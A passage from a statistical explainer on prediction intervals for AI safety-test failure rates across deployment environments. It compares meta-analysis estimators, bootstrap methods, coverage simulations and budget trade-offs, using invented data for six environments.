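The centre μ̂ is the weighted mean of the measured log-odds, with weights wⱼ = 1/(vⱼ + τ̂²). The standard error of that mean is SE = 1/√(Σwⱼ). The multiplier t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall.

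The square root contains two variances because the prediction has two sources of error. The new environment's true log-odds differ from μ with variance τ², and the estimate μ̂ differs from μ with variance SE². The two errors are independent, so their variances add.

### The interval for the six environments

The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ² is 0.71. With that value the weights add up to 7.53, so SE² is 0.133, and the weighted mean is −4.01, which converts to a failure rate of 1.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, using the normal multiplier of 1.96, is

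−4.01 ± 1.96 × √0.133 = −4.73 to −3.30, or 0.9% to 3.6%

For the prediction interval, the multiplier with four degrees of freedom is 2.78:

−4.01 ± 2.78 × √(0.711 + 0.133) = −6.56 to −1.46, or 0.14% to 19%

The upper limit is about three times 6.0%, the highest rate in the tests. Most of the width comes from τ̂², which makes up 84% of the sum under the square root.

With the Paule-Mandel estimate of 0.95, the mean hardly changes and the prediction interval widens to between 0.09% and 25%. REML, the default suggested earlier, gives 0.10% to 25%. Using the binomial-normal model's estimates in the same formula gives an upper limit of about 20%.

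In medicine, replacing a confidence interval with a prediction interval often changes the conclusion. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, cite a survey of Cochrane reviews whose confidence intervals excluded an average effect of zero. In about 70% of them, the prediction interval for the effect in a new study still included zero or effects in the opposite direction.

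### Why K − 2?

If evaluators knew τ², the correct multiplier would be 1.96. But they have to estimate it, and an error in the estimate affects both terms under the square root. A t multiplier allows for this, but it is exact only if the estimated total variance, divided by the true one and multiplied by K − 2, follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, which it generally doesn't. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018) give this condition in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* and consider the approximation appropriate only when there are many studies and the variation between them is large.

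One case does have an exact answer. If every environment had so many runs that sampling error vanished, τ̂² would be the ordinary sample variance of the log-odds, and the problem would be the textbook one of predicting the next draw from a normal distribution. The correct number of degrees of freedom is then K − 1. (Applied directly to the six measured log-odds, the textbook formula gives 0.09% to 23%.)

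The textbook problem has K − 1 degrees of freedom, even though its mean and variance are both unknown. Estimating two parameters, μ and τ², therefore doesn't justify K − 2, although people sometimes give that reason. Sampling error makes τ² harder to estimate, which lowers the degrees of freedom below K − 1 by an amount that depends on the data.

Higgins and colleagues similarly say that, for the mean, the right number of degrees of freedom depends on the amount of variation, the studies' standard errors and the number of studies, K. Earlier researchers had suggested K − 4, K − 2 and K − 1 for confidence intervals, and Higgins and colleagues chose K − 2 as a compromise that still works with three studies. Mátrai and colleagues see "no convincing theoretical basis" for K − 2.

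With six environments, using K − 1 gives an upper limit of 16%, while using K − 4 would give 48%. The choice would hardly matter with 50 environments.

### Variants of the formula

Cochrane's handbook now gives the prediction interval with K − 1 degrees of freedom. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) also uses K − 1, because confidence intervals based on the t distribution do, and the two intervals then coincide when the estimate of τ² is zero. Making the intervals coincide is a dubious goal for safety tests, where an estimate of zero from a few environments is weak evidence that they are all alike.

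Some programs use the normal multiplier of 1.96. According to Mátrai and colleagues, this is the default in the R package metafor. Cochrane's program uses it whenever the user selects the conventional confidence interval. Using this multiplier means treating the estimate of τ² as the true value, which is hard to defend with six environments.

Other variants change the standard error. The Hartung-Knapp method multiplies SE² by

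q = Σwⱼ(yⱼ − μ̂)²/(K − 1)

which compares the observed scatter of the measurements with the scatter that the estimated variances imply. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, put this standard error into the prediction interval, along with similar ones by Sidik and Jonkman and by Kenward and Roger.

For the six environments, q is 1.30 with the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ². With the Paule-Mandel estimate, q is exactly 1 and the adjustment has no effect, because that method sets τ² so that the sum equals K − 1.

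The Hartung-Knapp adjustment can make a confidence interval narrower than the conventional one when q is well below 1 (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2018, *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*). With six environments, this happens if q is below about 0.58. A common fix is to replace any q below 1 with 1.

The table compares the variants. "Upper limit" is the one-sided 95% limit explained below.

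| Multiplier and standard error | DerSimonian-Laird interval | Upper limit | Paule-Mandel interval | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.30% to 9.9% | 8% | 0.22% to 12% | 9% |
| t with K − 1 | 0.17% to 16% | 10% | 0.12% to 21% | 13% |
| t with K − 2 | 0.14% to 19% | 11% | 0.09% to 25% | 15% |
| t with K − 2, Hartung-Knapp | 0.13% to 20% | 12% | 0.09% to 25% | 15% |

The same six counts can therefore give an upper end anywhere from 10% to 25%. Hartung-Knapp makes little difference because it changes only SE², the smaller of the two variances. The multiplier and the estimator of τ² matter much more, so a safety report that gives a prediction interval should state both.

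### How bad could it be?

A hospital has little reason to worry that the failure rate might be lower than expected. It can put the whole 5% risk of error at the top and use a one-sided limit:

μ̂ + t × √(τ̂² + SE²), where t is now the 95th percentile

With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.13. The one-sided limit is 11% with DerSimonian-Laird, 14% with REML and 15% with Paule-Mandel. Each limit is lower than the upper end of the corresponding two-sided interval because it allows a 5% chance of a worse environment instead of 2.5%. A developer who switches between the two kinds of limit should say so, because the difference doesn't reflect a change in the model.

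The deployer often already has a maximum acceptable rate and wants to know how likely the new environment is to exceed it. Siemens and colleagues calculate this probability as the area under the same t distribution beyond the threshold. In one of their examples, a review of 22 studies, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improved a quality-of-life score by 7.4 points on average, but the prediction interval ran from 20 points better to 5 points worse. Siemens and colleagues estimate that 2.6% of comparable studies would find patients worse off by at least 5 points, the smallest change they count as harmful.

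For the six environments, suppose the hospital will accept a failure rate of up to 5%. The log-odds of 5% is −2.94, which is 1.16 times the square-root term above the mean. Using a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, as Siemens and colleagues do, the estimated probability that a new environment's failure rate exceeds 5% is 15%. With the Paule-Mandel estimate of τ², it is 18%. These probabilities are at least plausible, since one of the six tested environments had a failure rate above 5%. They depend on τ̂² just as the interval does, and Siemens and colleagues warn that they can be imprecise when data are limited.

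### Carrying the uncertainty about τ² through to the result

All the formulas so far put a single estimate of τ² under the square root and then adjust the multiplier. A more direct approach is to repeat the prediction for many plausible values of τ² and combine the results, which requires a distribution over those values. Bayesians get one by combining the data with a prior. Nagashima and colleagues instead use a confidence distribution, which summarises the confidence intervals at every level in a single curve and requires no prior.

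The curve comes from Cochran's Q, the weighted sum of squared deviations, which is 76.2 for the six environments. For any candidate value t of τ², one can calculate the probability H(t) that a new evaluation would produce a Q above 76.2. H(t) rises from about 0 when t is tiny to about 1 when t is huge, and it serves as the confidence that τ² is at most t.

Calculating H(t) requires the distribution of Q. Q is distributed as a weighted sum of K − 1 independent chi-squared variables, each with one degree of freedom. For the six environments, the five weights are 1 + 4.5t, 1 + 9.0t, 1 + 14.3t, 1 + 25.5t and 1 + 46.8t. They add up to 5 + 100.1t, the average value of Q found in the previous section.

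Noma and Schwarzer published the most recent version of this approach in August 2026. It works as follows.

1. Calculate Q from the measured log-odds.
2. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and find the smallest value of τ² for which H(τ²) is at least U. If H(0) is already above U, use zero.
3. With that τ², recalculate the weights 1/(vⱼ + τ²), the weighted mean μ̂ and its variance V = 1/Σwⱼ.
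4. Draw a plausible mean μ from a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance V.
5. Draw a log-odds for the new environment from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ².
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the draws from step 5 are the prediction limits, which the analyst then converts to failure rates.

For the six environments, half the draws of τ² are below about 0.9, but one in twenty is above about 4. The resulting interval is about 0.12% to 19%, with a one-sided upper limit of 12%. The ordinary formula gives almost the same results with the DerSimonian-Laird estimate and K − 2 degrees of freedom.

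The agreement is partly luck, and it disappears when the estimate of τ² is close to zero. Noma and Schwarzer reanalysed six comparisons of blood-thinning drugs with a placebo or control treatment for preventing stroke, where the estimated τ² was zero. The ordinary formula gave a prediction interval for the odds ratio of 0.24 to 0.59, and their method gave 0.20 to 0.77. Their interval is about 50% wider on the log scale because many of the sampled values of τ² were well above zero. An evaluator whose environments give similar results would see the same kind of difference between the two intervals.

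The earlier method of Nagashima and colleagues, a form of bootstrap, draws τ² from the same distribution but handles the mean differently. For each draw it calculates

θ_new = μ̂ + zτ − T × SE_HK

where z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, T is one from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, and SE_HK is the Hartung-Knapp standard error.

The Hartung-Knapp standard error is calculated from the observed scatter of the measurements, so it hardly depends on the τ² drawn and stays near 0.4 for the six environments. In Noma and Schwarzer's method, the standard deviation of the mean grows with τ², from 0.25 when τ² is 0.3 to 0.92 when τ² is 5. A draw with a lot of variation between environments therefore also has a very uncertain mean. This helps explain why the intervals from Noma and Schwarzer's method are usually a little wider, although the two methods nearly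 agree for these six environments.

Both methods treat the within-environment variances as known. Noma and Schwarzer caution that this may be inaccurate for rare events, and they don't claim that the final interval is exact.

### Intervals that need not be symmetric

The standard formula always centers the interval on μ̂ on the log-odds scale. If five environments had similar, low failure rates and a sixth had a much higher one, the plausible values for the mean would extend further above μ̂ than below it, which a symmetric interval can't show.

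Kronthaler and Held allow for skewed measurements by changing how they draw μ. For a candidate μ and a given τ², they compute a one-sided p-value for each environment, the probability of a measurement at least as high as the one observed. Most of the p-values are small if the candidate is too low and large if it is too high. Kronthaler and Held add the p-values, a method Eugene Edgington proposed in 1972. If the candidate is the true mean, each p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the sum has a known distribution. They use this to convert the sum into a confidence distribution for μ, which is skewed if the measurements are.

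Kronthaler and Held also draw τ² differently. They pick a random value from the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom and find the τ² at which the Paule-Mandel sum equals it. This extends the Q-profile interval from the previous section to every confidence level. The last step, as in Noma and Schwarzer's method, is to draw the new environment from a normal distribution with the sampled μ and τ². They recommend at least 100,000 repetitions, which take a few seconds.

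Kronthaler and Held illustrate their method with seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The estimate of τ² was only 0.03, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 2.13. The standard formula gave 9% confidence that the drugs would not reduce deaths in a new setting, or would increase them. The bootstrap gave 14%, and their full method gave 26%. All three figures come from the same data, yet a decision-maker could reasonably act differently on 9% than on 26%.

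The method gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.1% to 21% for the six environments, whose log-odds are almost symmetric around their mean. The one-sided upper limit is about 13%.

The asymmetry comes only from uncertainty about μ. Kronthaler and Held still assume that the true log-odds are normally distributed across environments, so their method would also misrepresent a separate cluster of bad environments.

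### The ensemble method

In 2019, Wang and Lee proposed a method that doesn't rely on the normal curve for the shape of the distribution. The measured log-odds are more spread out than the true ones because of sampling error, so the method pulls each one towards the mean:

θⱼ* = μ̂ + √(τ̂²/(τ̂² + vⱼ)) × (yⱼ − μ̂)

The factor is close to 1 for a precisely measured environment and smaller for an imprecisely measured one. When there are many environments, the adjusted values have a variance of about τ², and their percentiles are the prediction limits.

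With the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, the rate for environment 1 moves from 0.40% to 0.49% and the rate for environment 6 from 6.0% to 5.9%. No percentile of six values can lie outside their range, so the method can't predict a rate above 5.9% for a new environment, and calling the result a 95% interval would be a serious mistake.

The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of well-being in 22 countries, had a milder form of this problem. Its methods paper, *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*, uses the smallest and largest adjusted values as the limits and describes the result as a (K − 1)/(K + 1) prediction interval, or 91% for 22 countries. For six environments the level is 5/7, or 71%, which matches the earlier argument from exchangeability that a new environment has a two-in-seven chance of a measured rate outside the tested range. A 95% level requires 39 environments.

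If the estimate of τ² is zero, the factor is zero for every environment, and all the adjusted values equal μ̂. Mátrai and colleagues point out that the "interval" is then a single number. An evaluator with a few similar results would predict the same failure rate for every future environment, with no margin of error. An estimate of zero also narrows the interval from the ordinary formula, but that formula keeps the SE² term, so its interval is at least as wide as the confidence interval.

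### True rates and observed rates

To predict the rate that the hospital will observe in its own test of m runs, the interval must also allow for sampling error. When the expected number of failures is large enough, the analyst can add the sampling variance of the new measurement:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE² + v_new), where v_new ≈ 1/(mp) + 1/(m(1 − p))

Here p is a typical failure rate, such as 1.8%. With 1,000 runs in the new environment, v_new is about 0.06. The interval widens only slightly, from 0.14%–19% to 0.13%–20%, because v_new is small compared with the differences between environments.

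With 100 runs, the typical environment would have fewer than two failures, too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. It is better to draw a log-odds from the predictive distribution, convert it to a failure rate, and then draw the number of failures from a binomial distribution with that rate. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimator and K − 2 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 20 failures. The chance of no failures is about 25%.

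A trial of 100 runs with no failures would therefore not be surprising, and it would not show that the new environment is unusually safe. An environment with a true failure rate of 2%, slightly worse than typical, would produce no failures in 13% of such trials.

Higgins and colleagues consider the true effect the more relevant target in most cases. They think an interval for the observed effect may only be useful for designing a new study, because it depends on that study's size. In safety testing, comparing a forecast with a later measurement also requires the interval for the observed rate. The interval for the true rate is narrower, so using it for this comparison would make a good forecast appear to fail too often.

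### The converted mean is a median

The converted mean, 1.8%, is an estimate of the median failure rate. Half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, and converting log-odds to rates keeps the environments in the same order, so half of them have a failure rate above 1.8%.

The average is higher because the conversion stretches the upper half of the distribution more than the lower half. An environment one τ above the mean has a failure rate of 4.0%, which is 2.2 percentage points above the median. An environment one τ below it has a rate of 0.8%, only 1.0 point lower. When failures are rare,

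average rate ≈ median rate × e^(τ²/2)

With τ² = 0.71, the factor is about 1.4. The exact calculation averages 1/(1 + e^−θ) over the normal distribution and gives 2.5%. With the Paule-Mandel estimate, the average is 2.7% even though the median is slightly lower, at 1.7%.

The confidence interval of 0.9% to 3.6% is also for the median. An interval for the average would have to account for the uncertainty about τ² too, because the average depends on both parameters.

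A developer with thousands of equally busy deployments would underestimate the total number of failures by more than a quarter if they used 1.8% instead of 2.5%. If the fitted distribution is right, about four-fifths of the failures would occur in the half of the environments with higher failure rates.

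## How the intervals perform with few environments, and how many are needed

With few environments, none of the formulas in the previous section guarantees that a 95% prediction interval will contain the new environment's true failure rate 95% of the time, so statisticians test the formulas by simulation. For each simulated meta-analysis, they draw one extra true effect and check whether the interval contains it. The average coverage is the proportion of intervals that do so over thousands of repetitions.

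### Average coverage

Partlett and Riley simulated 10,000 meta-analyses in each of 80 settings. They varied the number of studies, the mix of study sizes, and the ratio of τ² to the typical within-study variance v. The table gives the average coverage of the usual formula, with the REML estimate and K − 2 degrees of freedom, when all studies were the same size.

| τ² divided by v | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 7 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
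| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

Coverage is near-perfect at K = 3 because the multiplier is so large. With one degree of freedom it is 12.7, but the exact multiplier would be 4.3 if sampling error were negligible. In that case, the interval is about three times as wide as it needs to be.

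With seven or ten studies, coverage drops below 90% when τ² is equal to v or half of it. In those settings the estimate of τ² is often zero, which shrinks the prediction interval to a confidence interval for the mean. With 30 studies and τ² at half of v, Mátrai and colleagues found a cluster of intervals that covered only about 40% of the true effects. In their setting v is 0.4 and τ is 0.45, so when the estimate of τ² is zero, the half-width is 2.05 × √(0.4/30) = 0.24, or about half of τ. About 40% of a normal distribution lies within half a standard deviation of its mean. Estimates of zero become rarer as K grows, but each one lowers coverage more because the standard error of the mean keeps shrinking.

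Coverage also depends on the sizes of the studies. With ten studies, one of them ten times larger than the rest, and τ² equal to half of v, Partlett and Riley found coverage of 84.8%. With 100 studies of mixed sizes and little between-study variation, the intervals were too wide and covered 99%. Using K − 3 degrees of freedom instead of K − 2 did not consistently help.

The next table summarises how the different methods did with 3 to 10 studies, across all the simulations.

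| Method | Average coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Usual formula, K − 2 | Nearly 100% at K = 3; from K = 5, about 95% if τ² is ten times v, and often 87% to 93% if the two are similar |
| Usual formula with the Hartung-Knapp standard error | Same pattern, but often several points lower when τ² is small |
| Usual formula with the normal multiplier | Too low, especially when τ² is small |
| Ensemble method | Too low, especially when τ² is small |
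| Bootstrap of Nagashima and colleagues | Close to 95%, even at K = 3 |
| Full method of Kronthaler and Held | Close to 95% with more than three studies |
| Method of Noma and Schwarzer | About 95% or slightly more, from K = 4 |

Only the three methods that account for the uncertainty about τ² have coverage close to 95%. Kronthaler and Held also tested a version of their method that fixes τ² at its estimate and changes nothing else. Its coverage was often below 80% with three studies, and approached 95% only with 50 studies and a lot of variation. This is good evidence that the simpler intervals are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty about τ².

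Of the three, the bootstrap has the most independent support. Its developers ran 25,000 simulated meta-analyses per setting, and the lowest coverage in their main set of simulations was 93.6%, with three studies and almost no variation. Mátrai and colleagues then tested it in 3,024 scenarios with 3 to 100 studies, and its average coverage stayed near 95% regardless of the number of studies or the amount of variation. Kronthaler and Held found the same in 4,000 repetitions per scenario, checking each interval against 10,000 new effects. Noma and Schwarzer ran 5,000 repetitions per scenario with 4 to 20 studies, and the coverage of their new method was usually at least as high as the bootstrap's. Only Noma and Schwarzer appear to have tested the new method so far.

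Methods with better coverage give wider intervals. In Noma and Schwarzer's reanalysis of six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, the usual formula gave a prediction interval of 0.58 to 1.14 for the risk ratio. Their method gave 0.49 to 1.20, which is about a third wider on the log scale.

Most of these simulations draw the measurements from a normal distribution, so they don't test what happens when failures are rare. One set by Nagashima and colleagues uses counts from two groups of 20 to 200 patients each. The bootstrap's coverage was still close to 95% in nearly all cases, but the event rates in the control group ranged from 5% to 65%, far above the 0.4% in environment 1.

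In the six invented environments, τ² is roughly eight to ten times the average v, so they fall near the top row of the first table, but their within-environment variances are unequal. When study sizes were mixed and the ratio was 10, Partlett and Riley found coverage of 92.1% with five studies and 93.6% with seven. For data like these, the usual formula should therefore give intervals that are only slightly too narrow on average.

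An evaluator can also move an evaluation into that top row by adding runs to lower v, whereas the author of a medical review has to accept the trials as they are. Since v is about 1 divided by the number of failures, getting it down to a tenth of τ² takes about 10/τ² failures per environment, which is 10 if τ is 1 and 40 if τ is 0.5. The extra runs don't reduce τ², but they make an estimate of zero for τ² much less likely. With six environments, the estimate is zero in 0.6% of evaluations when v is a tenth of τ², compared with the 22% calculated earlier for v equal to τ².

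### What a single interval covers

All the figures so far are averages over many intervals, but a deployer has only one. Mátrai and colleagues looked at how coverage varies from one interval to the next. With five studies and a lot of variation (an I² of 71%), the bootstrap intervals contained close to 95% of the true effects on average, but hardly any individual interval did. About 60% of the intervals contained more than 99% of the true effects, and a few contained only 20% to 60%.

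The distribution of coverage is lopsided because no interval can cover more than 100%. An interval twice as wide as the ideal one covers 99.99% of a normal distribution, a gain of five points over 95%, while one half as wide as the ideal covers 67%, a loss of 28 points. If the widths vary a lot, the average coverage can reach 95% only if most intervals are wider than the ideal.

The same thing happens when each of six environments has so many runs that its log-odds are known exactly, so sampling error isn't the cause. The usual formula's intervals then cover 96% of environments on average, but about 53% of the intervals cover more than 99%, and about one in 20 covers less than 80%.

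The distribution of coverage tightens slowly as the number of studies (K) increases. At K = 7 and similar variation, between 20% and 50% of intervals still covered more than 99% of the true effects, depending on the method. Nearly all the bootstrap intervals came close to 95% coverage only at K = 100.

The intervals with poor coverage tend to be narrow, because they come from test environments that happened to resemble each other. A narrow interval from six environments is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The problem gets worse if a hospital compares ten models, each tested in its own six environments, and picks the one with the lowest upper limit, because this favours models whose test environments were by chance unusually safe or unusually alike.

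A wide interval can also mislead, by suggesting that results vary more than they do. In the survey of Cochrane reviews mentioned earlier, about 70% of the prediction intervals included zero or the opposite effect. This does not show that most treatments fail in some settings. Mátrai and colleagues point out that the median review had only four studies, so most of the intervals were probably wider than the real spread of effects. Similarly, the upper limit of 19% for the six invented environments is not evidence that an environment with a 19% failure rate exists.

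A deployer who wants a guarantee about the specific interval they computed needs a tolerance interval, which contains at least a chosen share of environments, such as 95%, with a chosen confidence. For the six environments, ignoring sampling error, the one-sided 95% prediction limit from the textbook formula is about 14%. The tolerance limit, the failure rate that at least 95% of environments stay below with 95% confidence, is 43%. With 20 environments and the same mean and spread, the tolerance limit would be 17%.

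Coverage also doesn't distinguish between misses above the upper limit and misses below the lower one. Mátrai and colleagues found that average coverage hardly changed when the true effects were skewed or formed two clusters. But if a few environments are much worse than the rest, the misses will mostly be environments that are less safe than the interval predicted, and a two-sided coverage of 95% wouldn't show that.

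### What more environments buy

If sampling error within environments is negligible, the standard error of the mean is τ/√K, and the half-width of the usual prediction interval is

t × τ̂ × √(1 + 1/K), with K − 2 degrees of freedom

The table gives this half-width in units of τ̂. The last column shows the resulting upper end of the 95% interval when the mean log-odds is −4.1 and the estimated τ is 1.

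| Environments (K) | Half-width in units of τ̂ | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14.7 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 35% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 18.2% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 15.7% |
| 15 | 2.23 | 13.4% |
| 20 | 2.15 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 2.08 | 11.7% |
| No limit | 1.96 | 10.5% |

An interval from three environments is so wide that it is almost useless. The fourth, fifth and sixth environments each narrow it a great deal, and with 20 it is only about 10% wider than it would be with unlimited environments.

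Published advice on the minimum number of studies ranges from three to 30. Nagashima and colleagues consider their bootstrap valid with three. Partlett and Riley accept the usual formula from five studies if the variation is large and the studies are of similar size, and Cochrane's handbook also sets the minimum at five. Mátrai and colleagues advise against presenting any prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 if I² is below 50%. The advice differs mostly because it applies different standards. The lower numbers are enough for good coverage on average, but Mátrai and colleagues also want each individual interval to be trustworthy.

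For safety tests, 15 to 20 environments is a sensible target. Below that, Mátrai and colleagues would rather see the individual results than an interval. Publishing the individual rates is certainly right, but they don't consider the harm in leaving out the interval. A hospital still has to decide, and it may fall back on the pooled interval of 2.0% to 2.8%, which is much worse. A developer with six environments could publish all six rates with a bootstrap interval, and state that the interval's coverage could be far from 95%. Mátrai and colleagues recommend the bootstrap where an interval that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow, which is usually the case in safety.

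### Dividing a budget between environments and runs

Suppose building an environment takes the same resources as 1,000 runs, and the evaluator has already done 1,000 runs in each of the six environments. With resources for another 6,000 runs, the evaluator could double the runs in each environment, which would lower the upper end of the prediction interval from 25.3% to 25.1%, again taking the mean as −4.1 and τ as 1. Using the same resources to build three more environments and do 1,000 runs in each would lower it to 16.9%.

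The best split for estimating the mean follows from a short calculation. Write n for the runs per environment, σ²/n for the average within-environment variance, E for the cost of building an environment, measured in runs, and B for the whole budget. The variance of the mean over K environments is

(τ² + σ²/n)/K

The budget allows K = B/(E + n) environments. Substituting this gives

(τ² + σ²/n)(E + n)/B = (τ²E + σ² + τ²n + σ²E/n)/B

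Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

n = (σ/τ) × √E

The best number of runs per environment does not depend on the budget B, so an evaluator with a larger budget should build more environments and keep the number of runs in each the same. Zhou and colleagues give the equivalent formula for repeated runs of programming problems.

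In the invented data, the average v is 0.093 with 1,000 runs, so σ² is about 93. With τ = 1 and E = 1,000, the best n is about 305. The table compares ways to spend the original budget of 12,000.

| Environments | Runs in each | Variance of the mean | Upper end of the prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.262 | 68% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.182 | 25% |
| 8 | 500 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 9 | 333 | 0.142 | 17% |
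| 10 | 200 | 0.147 | 16% |

Nine environments are best for the mean, but eight or ten are nearly as good. The case for more environments is slightly stronger for the prediction interval, because the multiplier also falls as K grows.

The calculation assumes τ is known, which makes plans with few runs per environment look better than they are. An environment as safe as environment 1 would show no failures 45% of the time with 200 runs and 13% of the time with 500. When too many environments show no failures, τ² is hard to estimate, so testing eight environments with 500 runs each is probably better than testing ten with 200 each.

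The best number of runs is much lower when the outcome isn't rare. For the programming tests of Zhou and colleagues, the equivalent of σ²/τ² is about 0.28 instead of 93. Repeating a problem is worthwhile only if a new one costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88. They also found that using slightly too many or too few runs matters little. If problems were ten times as expensive as assumed, using five runs would widen the interval by 1.3%, and if they were a tenth as expensive, by 9%.

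If environments cost nothing to build, the formula gives the smallest possible number of runs in each. A company that samples from its own register of deployments might have almost no such cost. But with one run per environment, the evaluator can estimate the average failure rate and learns nothing about τ, because one pass or fail isn't enough to tell a bad environment from bad luck. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, on their benchmark, estimating τ is a better reason to repeat runs than improving precision.

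*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs, and uses the disagreement between runs of the same task to narrow the interval. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. But these intervals are for a model's average performance, so the improvement doesn't carry over to a prediction for one new environment.

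### Environments that resemble each other

An evaluator can easily raise K by writing variants of an existing scenario, for example by changing the company's name or swapping one email tool for another. If the model behaves similarly in all the variants, they add little information about how it will behave in other environments.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which earlier described runs that share a prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the prompts are worth about 29% of their number. The same formula works for environments:

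effective number = K/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants in each family, and ρ is the share of the between-environment variance due to differences between families. Suppose an evaluator writes four scenarios with five variants of each, and ρ is 0.6. The effective number of environments is then 20/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5.9. If the variants of each scenario all had the same failure rate, ρ would be 1 and the effective number would be 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes both extremes for related questions in a test, where perfectly correlated questions count as a single observation and uncorrelated ones count in full.

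Kaur's rule for red-teaming is stricter. When a red-teamer chooses each attack after seeing how the last one went, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attacks. By the same logic, if an evaluator kept adjusting an environment until the model failed, all the versions should count as one family.

Readers of safety reports can rarely make this correction themselves. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models, and none reported how strongly results within a group were correlated.

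The effective number is a shortcut for the variance of the mean, and Kaur warns against putting it into formulas that expect a real sample size. A prediction interval needs the variance within families and the variance between them separately. A three-level model estimates both. For environment i in family j, *A Guide to Conducting a Meta-Analysis with Non-Independent Effect Sizes* writes it in essentially this form:

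yᵢⱼ = μ + fⱼ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The term fⱼ, with variance τ_F², is how far family j lies from the overall mean. The term uᵢⱼ, with variance τ_E², is how far the environment lies from its family's mean. The last term is sampling error, with variance vᵢⱼ. The total variance of a measurement is τ_F² + τ_E² + vᵢⱼ, as set out in the paper on the R package *metaSEM*.

The true log-odds for an environment in a new family therefore varies around μ with variance τ_F² + τ_E². In the example with four families of five environments, suppose τ_F² = 0.6 and τ_E² = 0.4 (so τ² = 1), and there is no sampling error. The variance of the estimated mean is then 0.6/4 + 0.4/20 = 0.17. If the environments were unrelated, it would be 1/20 = 0.05.

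That difference widens the prediction interval by only a few percent. The degrees of freedom matter more, because most of the variance is between families and the evaluator has seen only four families. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to combine variance estimates of different quality, gives about 5.5 degrees of freedom. The half-width is therefore 2.5 × √1.17 = 2.7. The mean is −4.1, so the upper end of the interval is about 20%.

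An analyst who treated the 20 environments as unrelated would use 18 degrees of freedom and get an interval that ends at about 11%. Their estimate of τ² would average about 0.87 instead of 1, because variants of the same scenario are alike. For predicting a new kind of deployment, the 20 environments are about as informative as six or seven unrelated ones.

Variants are more useful if the hospital's setting clearly belongs to a tested family. The prediction can then start from that family's average, and its variance is only τ_E² plus the variance of that average, or 0.4 + 0.4/5 = 0.48. With 16 degrees of freedom for τ_E², the half-width is about 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from about a quarter to about four times the family's typical odds of failure.

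With so few families, the usual corrections for clustering can also fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests with groups of related questions and compared several kinds of interval for a model's average score. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. An estimate of τ_F² from four families is as unreliable as an estimate of τ² from four environments, so an evaluator with 20 environments should spread them over as many different scenarios as possible.

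## Prior information and methods that do not assume a normal distribution

With six test environments, τ could be anywhere between about 0.56 and 2.5. An evaluator who can't build more environments can use outside information about τ, or drop the assumption of a normal distribution and use only the ranking of the tested failure rates.

### From a prior on τ to a prediction

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of τ was before the tests. Multiplying the prior p(τ) by the probability of the measured log-odds gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. With a flat prior on μ,

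p(τ | y) ∝ p(τ) × SE × ∏ⱼ (vⱼ + τ²)^(−1/2) × exp(−½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − μ̂)²/(vⱼ + τ²))

where the weighted mean μ̂ and its standard error SE both depend on τ. If τ were known, the new environment's log-odds would follow a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance τ² + SE². The prediction averages these normal distributions over the posterior:

p(θ_new | y) = ∫ Normal(θ_new; μ̂, τ² + SE²) p(τ | y) dτ

The average has heavier tails than a single normal distribution because it includes some large values of τ.

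Two common priors are the half-normal, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and the half-Cauchy, which has a much heavier tail. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) calculates what such priors imply before any data are observed. The last column gives the factor around the median odds that would contain 95% of environments.

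| Prior on τ | Median τ | 95th percentile of τ | Factor for the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 9 |
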